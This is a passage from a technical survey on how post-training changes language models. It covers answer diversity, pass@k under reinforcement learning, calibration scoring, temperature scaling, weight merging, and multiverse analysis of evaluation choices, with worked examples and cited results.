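where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. (A smaller β means stronger optimization, the reverse of its role in the formula for sycophancy.) If 80 percent of raters prefer *y* and β is 0.1, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. The minority view has almost vanished, even though one rater in five preferred it.

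Real training does not reach this ideal solution. Slocum and colleagues also point out that some disagreement is noise. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and where the minority choice was a mistake, favoring the majority improves the model. This justifies favoring the majority on factual errors and bad writing, but not on political opinions, where the disagreement is real.

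For opinions, the right target is the population's distribution of answers rather than the highest diversity. In Slocum and colleagues' imaginary survey about reducing income inequality, 55 percent of people choose one policy and 20, 15 and 10 percent choose the others. Two randomly chosen people would give different answers 62.5 percent of the time. If a model gave the first answer 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, two of its answers would differ only 6 percent of the time. If it chose evenly among the four, they would differ 75 percent of the time, more often than the public's. An evaluator would therefore have to compare the model's distribution with the population's, which neither a diversity score nor a count of acceptable answers does.

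In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) examined whether models reproduce the variety of conceptual associations in human populations, and found that alignment made the models' associations less varied. Shypula and colleagues regard this as compatible with their own results, since a model can produce many usable programs or stories without reflecting how a population thinks.

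### When every answer is the same

In the extreme case, a model gives essentially the same answer every time an evaluator asks a question. *The Alignment Tax* measured how often this happened on 790 TruthfulQA questions, with ten samples per question. The tuned model's answers all fell into one group on 40 percent of the questions when the researcher grouped them by shared word pairs, and on 79 percent when the researcher used an embedding model. At the same similarity threshold, one embedding model put all ten answers together on 78 percent of questions and another on 92 percent.

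The evidence that tuning makes answers less diverse is stronger than the evidence for how large the effect is. In a separate comparison of Qwen3-14B before and after tuning, which grouped answers by word pairs, the share of questions with only one group of answers rose from 1.0 to 28.5 percent. In the main test, 38 percent of questions still had only one group when the sampling temperature was raised to 1.5. In the Zephyr models, which other developers built from Mistral-7B, the share was 0 percent for the base model, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO. It was only 0.5 percent for the final Tülu 3, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always cause collapse on this scale, although Zephyr and Tülu 3 also differ in their base models and data.

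The diversity measure in *The Alignment Tax* doesn't check for correctness, so some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers. This suits the paper, which is about detecting errors. Some detection methods look for disagreement among a model's answers, and they fail when the model repeats the same mistake ten times.

Changing the prompt can restore some variety. *The Alignment Tax* cites a study of a technique called Verbalized Sampling. In that study, a diversity score fell from 20.8 to 10.8 percent after DPO, but a different prompt recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining. Removing the chat template can also restore variety, so low diversity under an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the model has lost the other answers.

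Conversely, a model can pass every quality check and still be repetitive. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 10,000 random personas in a fixed data format, and more than a tenth were called Astrid. They measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of correctly formatted personas, so better formatting couldn't make up for repetition. Ordinary DPO made the model's output less varied, particularly when the model trained on its own latest responses. Training it instead to prefer rare responses among the good ones made its personas up to 45.6 percent more varied than ordinary DPO did, with no loss of quality.

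### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

The number of samples can also determine which model appears more diverse. Suppose that 87.5 percent of a tuned model's outputs are valid but it can produce only 20 different valid programs, while 25 percent of the base model's outputs are valid and it can produce 1,000. With 32 samples, the tuned model produces about 15 different valid programs and the base model about 8. With 320 samples, the tuned model produces all 20 of its programs and the base model about 77. Shypula and colleagues' finding holds for 32 samples but might not for thousands.

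Researchers disagree about reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming for much the same reason. Their usual metric is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A hypothetical base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the average solve rate rises from 10 to 72 percent. With 64 attempts, it falls from 99.9 to 80 percent, because the trained model can no longer solve two of the problems.

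Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with checkable rewards did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when *k* was large. The paper concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already reach. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training on more varied tasks. Its model beat the base model across a wide range of *k* and solved some problems that the base model failed however many times it tried. Both results could be right, since the amount and variety of training differed.

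In the idealized theory, training doesn't narrow the range of training problems a model can solve. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy applies here too. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every problem, $e^{1/\beta}$, where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Pass@*k* would then rise at every *k* for any problem the model could already solve, and stay at zero for the rest. Correct solutions would also keep their relative proportions. If a trained model can no longer solve problems it once could, the cause must be some difference between actual training and this ideal, such as learning one problem changing how the model approaches another. Lanchantin and colleagues note that without the penalty, putting all the probability on one of several equally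 good responses is also an ideal solution.

Training on human preferences can also make a model lose correct solutions. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, although raters prefer a different approach 60 percent of the time. If the original model used both approaches equally often and β is 0.1, then under their formula training reduces the use of coordinates from 50 percent of attempts to 1.7 percent. If coordinates always work, the chance of solving the problem within ten attempts falls from 99.9 to 16 percent. Their remedy controls diversity separately from the penalty for departing from the original model, and it improved accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model had many attempts.

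Pass@*k* doesn't directly measure diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues observe that a model that repeats one correct solution gets a perfect score. When *k* is very large, the metric can also overstate what a base model can do. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63 percent chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts. A base model's lead at such a large *k* could come partly from luck, and evaluators would have to check the reasoning behind the correct answers to find out.

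## Confidence and calibration

Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the model gives that answer. By this measure, a model whose answers vary less after tuning has become more confident, which is a harm only if its accuracy doesn't rise to match. Evaluators can also read confidence from token probabilities or ask the model to state it as a number, and they can score calibration with several formulas. Each of these choices can change whether tuning appears to make calibration worse.

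### How evaluators obtain a confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the probability of the most likely answer letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also used a variant called P(True), in which the model reads a proposed answer and the evaluator records the probability the model gives to the word "True". Longer answers are a problem for the direct method because they can be phrased in several ways. A model that is certain about the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so neither phrase's probability reflects that certainty.

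To get a stated confidence, the evaluator prompts the model to rate how likely its answer is to be correct, either as a percentage or with a phrase such as "almost certain". This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. But the rating is itself generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities of the answer.

To measure agreement, the evaluator asks the same question many times, groups answers that mean the same thing even if they are worded differently, and uses the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. This takes a lot of compute, and with ten samples the confidence can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

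### Three ways to score it

Let $f_i$ be the model's confidence in answer $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With the $N$ answers sorted by confidence into bins $B_m$, the formula for ECE is:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

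$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

The AUROC is the usual measure of whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which neither formula measures directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores give about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

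ECE can miss miscalibration within a bin. If half of a model's answers have 91 percent confidence and 99 percent accuracy, and the other half have 99 percent confidence and 91 percent accuracy, all of them fall in the 90 to 100 percent bin. Average confidence and average accuracy in that bin are both 95 percent, so the ECE is 0, even though the model has higher confidence in the half where it is less accurate.

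The Brier score combines several properties. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\text{acc})^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{effect of accuracy}}$$

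A model can improve its Brier score by being better calibrated, by separating its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, or by getting nearly everything right.

### A reversal between ECE and Brier score

Suppose a base model assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and gets 60 percent of them right. One tuned version assigns 98.2 percent confidence to every answer and gets 80 percent right. A second tuned version also gets 80 percent right, but its confidence varies. It assigns 99.7 percent confidence to half its answers and gets 95 percent of those right, and it assigns 77.5 percent confidence to the other half and gets 65 percent of those right.

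| Model | ECE | Brier | AUROC | ECE after correction | Brier after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Tuned, constant confidence | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Tuned, varied confidence | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.14 |

Tuning worsens calibration as measured by expected calibration error (ECE) but improves the Brier score. Both results are correct because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Calibration error adds 0.033 to the first tuned model's Brier score, but the model's higher accuracy lowers the uncertainty term from 0.24 to 0.16, which more than offsets this.

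The correction in the last two columns is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature, chosen on separate questions with known answers. A confidence of 98.2 percent is a log-odds of about 4.0, and 80 percent is about 1.39, so a temperature of 2.9 removes the first tuned model's calibration error. The second model needs a temperature of 2. When each answer has a single confidence, this division doesn't change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stays the same.

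After correction, the second tuned model is the most useful of the three, because a user could trust half its answers and check the rest. The base model's confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check, even though its ECE is perfect. A rise in ECE after tuning may therefore be only a change of scale, which one number can correct, or it may reflect lost information that rescaling cannot restore.

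### The first results on RLHF

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the effect widely known with plots showing a higher calibration error after post-training than before. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report didn't analyze how the distribution of the model's probabilities had changed. Without that analysis, readers couldn't tell whether the tuned model still gave its right answers more probability than its wrong ones.

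Kadavath and colleagues had already found that RLHF's damage to calibration could be mostly in the scale of the log-probabilities. Their RLHF models looked badly calibrated at first, but dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 made the models fairly well calibrated on several tests. However, they examined RLHF only briefly, and their main results were about base models, whose good calibration also depended on the question format. The models had to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

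Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, looked for a better source of confidence in tuned models. They compared stated confidence with the models' answer probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples per question because most of the companies didn't provide token probabilities. The comparison was therefore with agreement among samples, although people often cite the paper for the finding that stated confidence beats token probabilities. These are the results on 1,000 trivia questions, using the simplest prompt for stated confidence. The third measure is the area under a curve of accuracy as the model answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is surest about.

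| Model | ECE: sampled / stated | Brier: sampled / stated | Area: sampled / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.142 / 0.138 | 0.869 / 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.077 / 0.084 | 0.950 / 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.117 / 0.160 | 0.915 / 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.137 / 0.141 | 0.882 / 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.156 / 0.186 | 0.865 / 0.793 |

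Stated confidence has a lower ECE than sampling in all five models, but a higher (worse) Brier score in four of them, although the differences for GPT-4 and Claude 2 could be due to chance. Tian and colleagues applied temperature scaling before calculating the Brier scores, so these scores mostly reflect accuracy and separation. Sampling's better Brier scores may come partly from higher accuracy, because the evaluator uses the most common of ten answers, which is often better than a single attempt.

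The choice of questions matters too. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence had a better Brier score than confidence estimated from ten samples in all five models, perhaps because all ten samples can repeat the same common falsehood. Asking for several candidate answers before the probabilities also often helped. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, asking for four guesses lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065.

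### Which training stage does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues reported in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) that instruction tuning worsened calibration and that RLHF afterward added no significant error. They measured token probabilities in LLaMA-7B on general text, factual text and MMLU. The harm from instruction tuning grew with repeated passes through the data and was greater with Alpaca, whose examples were written by a GPT model, than with conversations written by volunteers. After one pass through the volunteers' data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than its base model, and only later passes made it worse.

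The study's finding that RLHF added little calibration error is weaker than it sounds, because that stage used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In the study's instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA barely harmed calibration even over several passes through the data, so the small effect of RLHF may be due to LoRA. The study also used GPT-4's rankings of responses as preference data instead of human feedback.

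*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in the Zephyr models. Judged by agreement among 50 samples per question, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that base training and SFT both penalize a model according to the probability it gave to the actual text. If a model were 70 percent confident on questions where it was right 60 percent of the time, it could reduce that penalty by lowering its confidence, so training should remove the error. Reinforcement learning and DPO don't have this property, and a model can often earn more reward by putting nearly all its probability on the best-scoring answer.

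SFT could also harm calibration under this theory. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training data, and a small set of repetitive instructions doesn't resemble MMLU. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that calibration declined as the model made more passes through the same examples.

Preference tuning also affects the confidence that models state. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT models with versions trained further by PPO or DPO. The further-trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores, while the SFT models used a wider range. To find the reason, Leng and colleagues attached random confidence scores to existing responses and used reward models to compare them. When two responses differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence one higher, even if the response was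 poor.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in how one reward model scored expressions of certainty. Plain statements received the highest average reward (4.03), followed by emphatically certain ones (0.82) and hedged ones (−1.86). Language models still favored confident phrases over hedged ones at higher sampling temperatures, so the temperature correction that worked for Kadavath and colleagues' token probabilities doesn't necessarily fix a model's wording.

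In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary PPO raised the ECE of stated confidence and lowered its AUROC, while accuracy generally improved. The fall in AUROC matters because rescaling the stated confidence can't repair it. PPO did better when the reward model was trained to favor high confidence only in good responses. On school mathematics, its ECE was then 6.4 points lower than ordinary PPO's and its accuracy 2.7 points higher.

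Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can cause overconfidence even when no human preferences are involved. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that this training produced extremely overconfident models, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave much better calibration but smaller performance gains. These models reason before they decide, and the tokens that express the decision mostly repeat the conclusion of that reasoning. The probability of those tokens therefore measures how sure the model is of what it concluded, rather than how likely the conclusion is to be right.

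Reasoning models differ in how they spread probability across answers. Müller and colleagues found that the final probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral concentrated on one option, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out, with calibration as good as or better than in their base models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their written reasoning, whereas gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't examine how the companies trained the models.

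Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured calibration before and after fine-tuning in models that process both images and text, and found that it improved on more datasets than it worsened.

### Six pairs with and without the template

The clearest recent evidence on token probabilities comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who measured expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier scores for six pairs of base and tuned models. Most of the rise in ECE was already present when the tuned models were tested in plain text, so the chat template isn't the main cause. In the table, the base models use plain text and the tuned models use their chat template.

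| Model | Accuracy: base / tuned | ECE: base / tuned | Brier: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% / 69% | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% / 79% | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% / 73% | 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% / 83% | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% / 58% | 0.06 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% / 74% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.14 / 0.24 |

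Brier scores got worse in all six models even though accuracy rose, so the increase in calibration error outweighed the benefit of more right answers. The reversal in the invented example therefore doesn't occur here. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.42 after tuning. A model that was completely certain of every answer and got 58 percent right would have the same scores.

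Gemma's probabilities might still contain information. For example, its right answers might typically have a probability of 99.99 percent and its wrong ones 99 percent. Both are close to certainty and fall in the same bin, but a temperature correction would spread them apart. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't report scores after such a correction, so the table shows overconfidence but not how much of it rescaling would remove.

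They also measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a stated phrase. The tuned models had worse ECE and Brier scores than their base models with all three methods, in plain text and in chat format. Stated percentages were much worse than answer-letter probabilities in all six tuned models, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues' work might suggest. For Llama 3.1 8B in chat format, the ECE was 0.51 for stated percentages and 0.17 for letters.

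A difference in the tests may explain much of this. Tian and colleagues asked each model about an answer it had chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that gave each option 80 percent would have an ECE of 0.55, even if 80 percent of the answers it chose itself were right. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the options in the assistant's turn, the models' confidence in the four options summed to an average of 198 to 315 percent, depending on the method, though only one option could be right.

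Moving the same option from the assistant's turn to the user's turn lowered confidence by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases, and improved calibration. A sycophantic model would do the opposite and be surer of users' answers than of its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias, but the models hadn't chosen most of the answers in the assistant's turn, and a model might reasonably assume that an assistant had some reason for giving them. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2 and in tests without listed options.

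### Adding or averaging log-probabilities

Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, found that the choice between adding and averaging the log-probabilities of an option's tokens can reverse a calibration ranking while barely changing accuracy. They compared three models of the same size: a Mistral base model, its tuned version, and BioMistral, which other researchers had made by training an older tuned Mistral on medical papers. The models sorted 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into categories such as "METHODS" and "CONCLUSIONS". The study averaged expected calibration error (ECE) over two prompts and three levels of numerical precision.

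| Model | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Mistral tuned | 0.237 | 0.096 |
| BioMistral | 0.097 | 0.290 |

Rasmussen and Qin emphasize the reversal between the tuned Mistral and BioMistral, but those models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate an effect of tuning. The first two rows compare a base model with its own tuned version, and the reversal appears there too. In all six combinations of prompt and precision, the tuned model has higher ECE when the evaluator adds and lower ECE when the evaluator averages. Some of the gaps are small, and the study reports no margins of error for ECE.

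The tuned Mistral has the better Brier score under both rules, probably because it is far more accurate. With averaging and one of the prompts, the base model got only 28 to 35 percent of the sentences right, about the same as always choosing the most common category. Yet its ECE in those results was as low as 0.054, which is lower than the ECE in half of the tuned model's results with averaging.

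Averaging token log-probabilities instead of adding them changes calibration because it works much like raising the temperature. Suppose two category names have three tokens each and their total log-probabilities differ by 6. Adding gives odds of about 400 to 1, or 99.8 percent confidence. Averaging divides the difference by 3, which gives odds of about 7 to 1, or 88 percent confidence. The actual names had three to five tokens, so averaging reduced the tuned Mistral's overconfidence and probably made BioMistral, which had little overconfidence to correct, underconfident.

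In a smaller test, Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures on 200 sentences and applied them to another 200, using the adding rule. The best temperatures were 2.2 to 4.6 for the tuned Mistral and 1.3 to 1.7 for BioMistral. Afterward, the ECEs were similar, at 0.07 to 0.10 for the tuned model and 0.06 to 0.11 for BioMistral. This suggests that most of the difference was in scale. They didn't fit temperatures under the averaging rule, so it's unclear whether any of the reversal would remain. They also used test sentences to choose the prompts and ran the tuned model without its chat template, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the mechanism.

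### Whether agreement among samples stays calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of calibration on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model five worked examples and scored its most common answer. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many tuned models were overconfident.

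Reasoning before answering could make base models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. Suppose 60 percent of samples agree on each question and the most common answer is right 98 percent of the time. The ECE is then 0.38. If tuning raised agreement to 95 percent without changing accuracy, the ECE would fall to 0.03, so the loss of variety would improve calibration. Tuning can therefore raise or lower ECE, depending on whether the base model's samples agree too much or too little to begin with.

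Müller and colleagues tested agreement on much longer answers. Their benchmark has 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per prompt. Of four methods, only agreement gave well-calibrated confidence for tuned and reasoning models. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and had little relation to accuracy, except in some reasoning models.

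Müller and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the overconfidence Nakkiran and colleagues saw in tuned models, but the two studies used different measures. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If accuracy rises steadily from 20 to 60 percent as confidence rises from 50 to 100 percent, the correlation is perfect, yet the model is overconfident at every level. Müller and colleagues also inspected calibration plots and expected calibration error, so the difference in measures probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. Their tests of long answers left out base models, which couldn't follow the task well enough, so the results show that agreement can be useful after tuning but not whether it was more useful before.

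### Mixing the base and tuned weights

Developers who have a model's weights can try to recover its calibration by merging it with its base model. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, mostly with a variant that follows a curve between the two models. They wanted to fix severe miscalibration. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, tuning raised ECE from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66 in seven model pairs, while accuracy changed by at most 3 points. On difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent.

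Mixing the tuned weights with the base weights restored much of the calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on those science questions, a mixture of 70 percent tuned and 30 percent base weights had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. It also answered 33.0 percent correctly, more than either the base model (31.5) or the tuned one (29.1). For the larger Gemma models, mixing raised MMLU-Pro accuracy more than 4 points above that of the tuned versions. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, because dividing all the log-probabilities by the same number never changes which option comes first.

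The accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, since Hu and colleagues highlight the best mixture for each test. They also report that an equal mixture works well across benchmarks, which would avoid this problem. Merging also improved the range of views a model expresses. On a test of how closely models match the distribution of people's answers, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

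The trade-off remains. As the share of base weights increased, instruction-following declined and toxicity rose. Hu and colleagues warn developers to repeat their safety tests on any merged model. For developers who only need better probabilities, temperature scaling is a better first step because it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

### How much a correction can recover

A single temperature is sometimes too crude. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. They therefore predict a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent or more over earlier methods across three benchmarks.

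Temperature scaling also cannot fully correct overconfidence when a model is usually wrong, because dividing log-odds can bring a confidence of 95 percent down toward 50 but never below it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated an aspect of the emotion in texts and stated its confidence. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 0.624 to 0.351, while a method that can also shift all the log-odds up or down lowered it to 0.005.

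That near-perfect ECE means the corrected confidences reflected how often the model was wrong, but they gave almost no help in finding the answers that were right. Judging from the figures, the model was right only about 15 percent of the time. Giving every answer 15 percent confidence would produce a Brier score of about 0.13, and the corrected confidences scored 0.130.

Post-training usually makes raw token probabilities overconfident, and the same change appears as greater firmness in tests of sycophancy. This holds across many model families, with or without a chat template, though some multimodal and reasoning models are exceptions. Whether usable confidence also gets worse is less certain. Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the calibration error in their RLHF models with a single temperature. But Leng and colleagues found that PPO made stated confidence worse at separating right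 answers from wrong ones, and Tian and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 2 generally did worse than its base model on both the area measure and ECE. The area measure also falls when a model becomes less accurate, so it isn't purely a test of confidence. Comparing base and tuned models after fitting a correction to each would show how much of the harm remains, but the large studies of paired models have mostly reported uncorrected scores.

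## Measuring how far a conclusion depends on the design

Researchers often learn that a result depends on the prompt format or scoring rule only when someone else repeats the study and finds the opposite effect. They could find out earlier by testing other formats and scoring rules themselves.

### Running every defensible version

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016. It starts with a list of choices that a competent researcher could have made differently. Each complete combination of choices is called a specification. The researcher computes the result for every specification, or for a random sample if there are too many, and reports what share of the results is positive and what share is negative. In 2020, Simonsohn and colleagues described a similar method, the specification curve, which plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each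 one underneath. A reader can then see whether, for example, all the negative results come from one scoring rule. The number of specifications grows quickly as choices are added. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) includes a multiverse of 960 specifications for a single social-science study.

In this invented example, a developer's final model has gone through SFT and then preference tuning, and a researcher measures the change in accuracy with two scoring rules, two prompt formats and two baselines. The table gives the eight results in percentage points.

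| Prompt format | Scoring rule | Compared with base model | Compared with SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Strict matching | −8 | −5 |
| Plain text | Normalized matching | −2 | +3 |
| Chat template | Strict matching | +26 | −6 |
| Chat template | Normalized matching | +28 | +3 |

Four results show an alignment tax and four show a bonus. To find the choice that matters most, the researcher can average the results for each option. The four plain-text results average −3 and the four chat results about +13, a gap of 16 points. The gap is smaller for the baseline (12 points) and the scoring rule (6 points). But the format matters only in comparisons with the base model, where it changes the result by 30 points or more. In comparisons with the SFT checkpoint, it makes a difference of at most one point, and the scoring rule alone determines whether the result is a tax or a bonus.

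Some of the eight specifications may be invalid, so the even split doesn't mean that tuning is equally likely to help or hurt. If the base model often fails to answer in the chat template, +26 and +28 are artifacts. If the claim is about ability, strict matching is unsuitable too. The remaining results, −2, +3 and +3, are compatible. Post-training as a whole lowered the score by 2 points, while preference tuning raised it by 3, so SFT must have lowered it by 5.

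*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires all the specifications to estimate the same quantity, since otherwise the spread in results may only reflect changes in the question. By that standard, the two baselines belong in separate analyses, and so do effective diversity and variety of wording.

Screening out invalid specifications also gives researchers a chance to remove inconvenient results. Gao and Xiao (2026) guard against this in *When AI Analysts Disagree* by screening before computing any estimates. One AI agent lists the possible choices in a published study, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the work. Across ten studies from a management journal, the share of valid specifications whose estimates had the same sign as the published result ranged from 22 to 100 percent. In three of the studies, the second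 agent rejected the original paper's main choice. The process cost tens of dollars per paper, but rerunning language models on benchmarks could cost far more than reanalyzing existing data.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, applied a similar method to comparisons between language models. If model A scores higher than model B in $N_+$ of the $N$ specifications and lower in $N_-$, the share that goes against the majority is

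$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{N}.$$

This share is 0 when the sign never changes and 0.5 when the specifications split evenly, as in the invented grid. It doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

The study compared three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the randomness of decoding, the number of worked examples and the scoring rule. For the least stable pair of models on each benchmark, the share ranged from 25 percent on a test of social bias to 48 percent on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, it fell to 36 percent when scoring used only written answers and to 0 when scoring used only the likelihood of fixed options. Much of the instability on TruthfulQA came from mixing two scoring methods that may not measure the same thing.

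Some choices are hidden in the evaluation software. Li and colleagues ran nominally the same TruthfulQA test on one model in three widely used packages, and the scores differed by up to 21.7 points, partly because each package scored something different.

### Crossed designs and what averaging can't remove

In a crossed design, researchers test every model in every format. They can then calculate the interaction between model and format, which is how much more the format changes one model's score than the other's:

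$$\text{interaction} = [S(T,\text{chat}) - S(T,\text{plain})] - [S(B,\text{chat}) - S(B,\text{plain})]$$

This is how much the measured difference changes when the format changes. In the grid, with normalized matching and the base model as the baseline, the change is 28 − (−2) = 30 points.

Averaging over several prompts helps with one kind of interaction. Suppose each wording shifts the difference between the models by a random amount, with a standard deviation σ of 6 points. The average over *K* independent wordings is

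$$\bar\Delta = \text{true difference} + b + \text{random error of about } \sigma/\sqrt{K},$$

where *b* is any bias that all the wordings share. With 16 wordings the random error shrinks to 1.5 points, but *b* stays the same. If all 16 use a chat template that the base model can't handle, the researcher gets a precise estimate of the wrong number. Averaging over the two formats doesn't help either, because the mean of −2 and +28 is +13, which isn't the effect in either format.

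Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, offer a sensible rule: researchers should average over features that a reported result doesn't name and whose versions are interchangeable, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the options. They should report results separately for each setting that is named, such as the number of worked examples in "accuracy with two worked examples", and do the same when they are unsure which kind of feature they have.

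The main example compares two small tuned models on the science test ARC-Easy, averaging over 16 combinations of wording and option order. With no worked examples, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B, but with two, it scored 16.6 points above. Averaging over both settings puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal.

The reversal came mostly from Llama, whose accuracy dropped from 88.5 to 67.7 percent when the two worked examples appeared directly before the question. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns in a conversation, Llama scored about 89 percent. So the apparent effect of the examples came largely from their layout, and it was much larger for Llama than for the other models. Testing more wordings with the same layout would not have removed this effect.

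### How sensitive models are to the prompt

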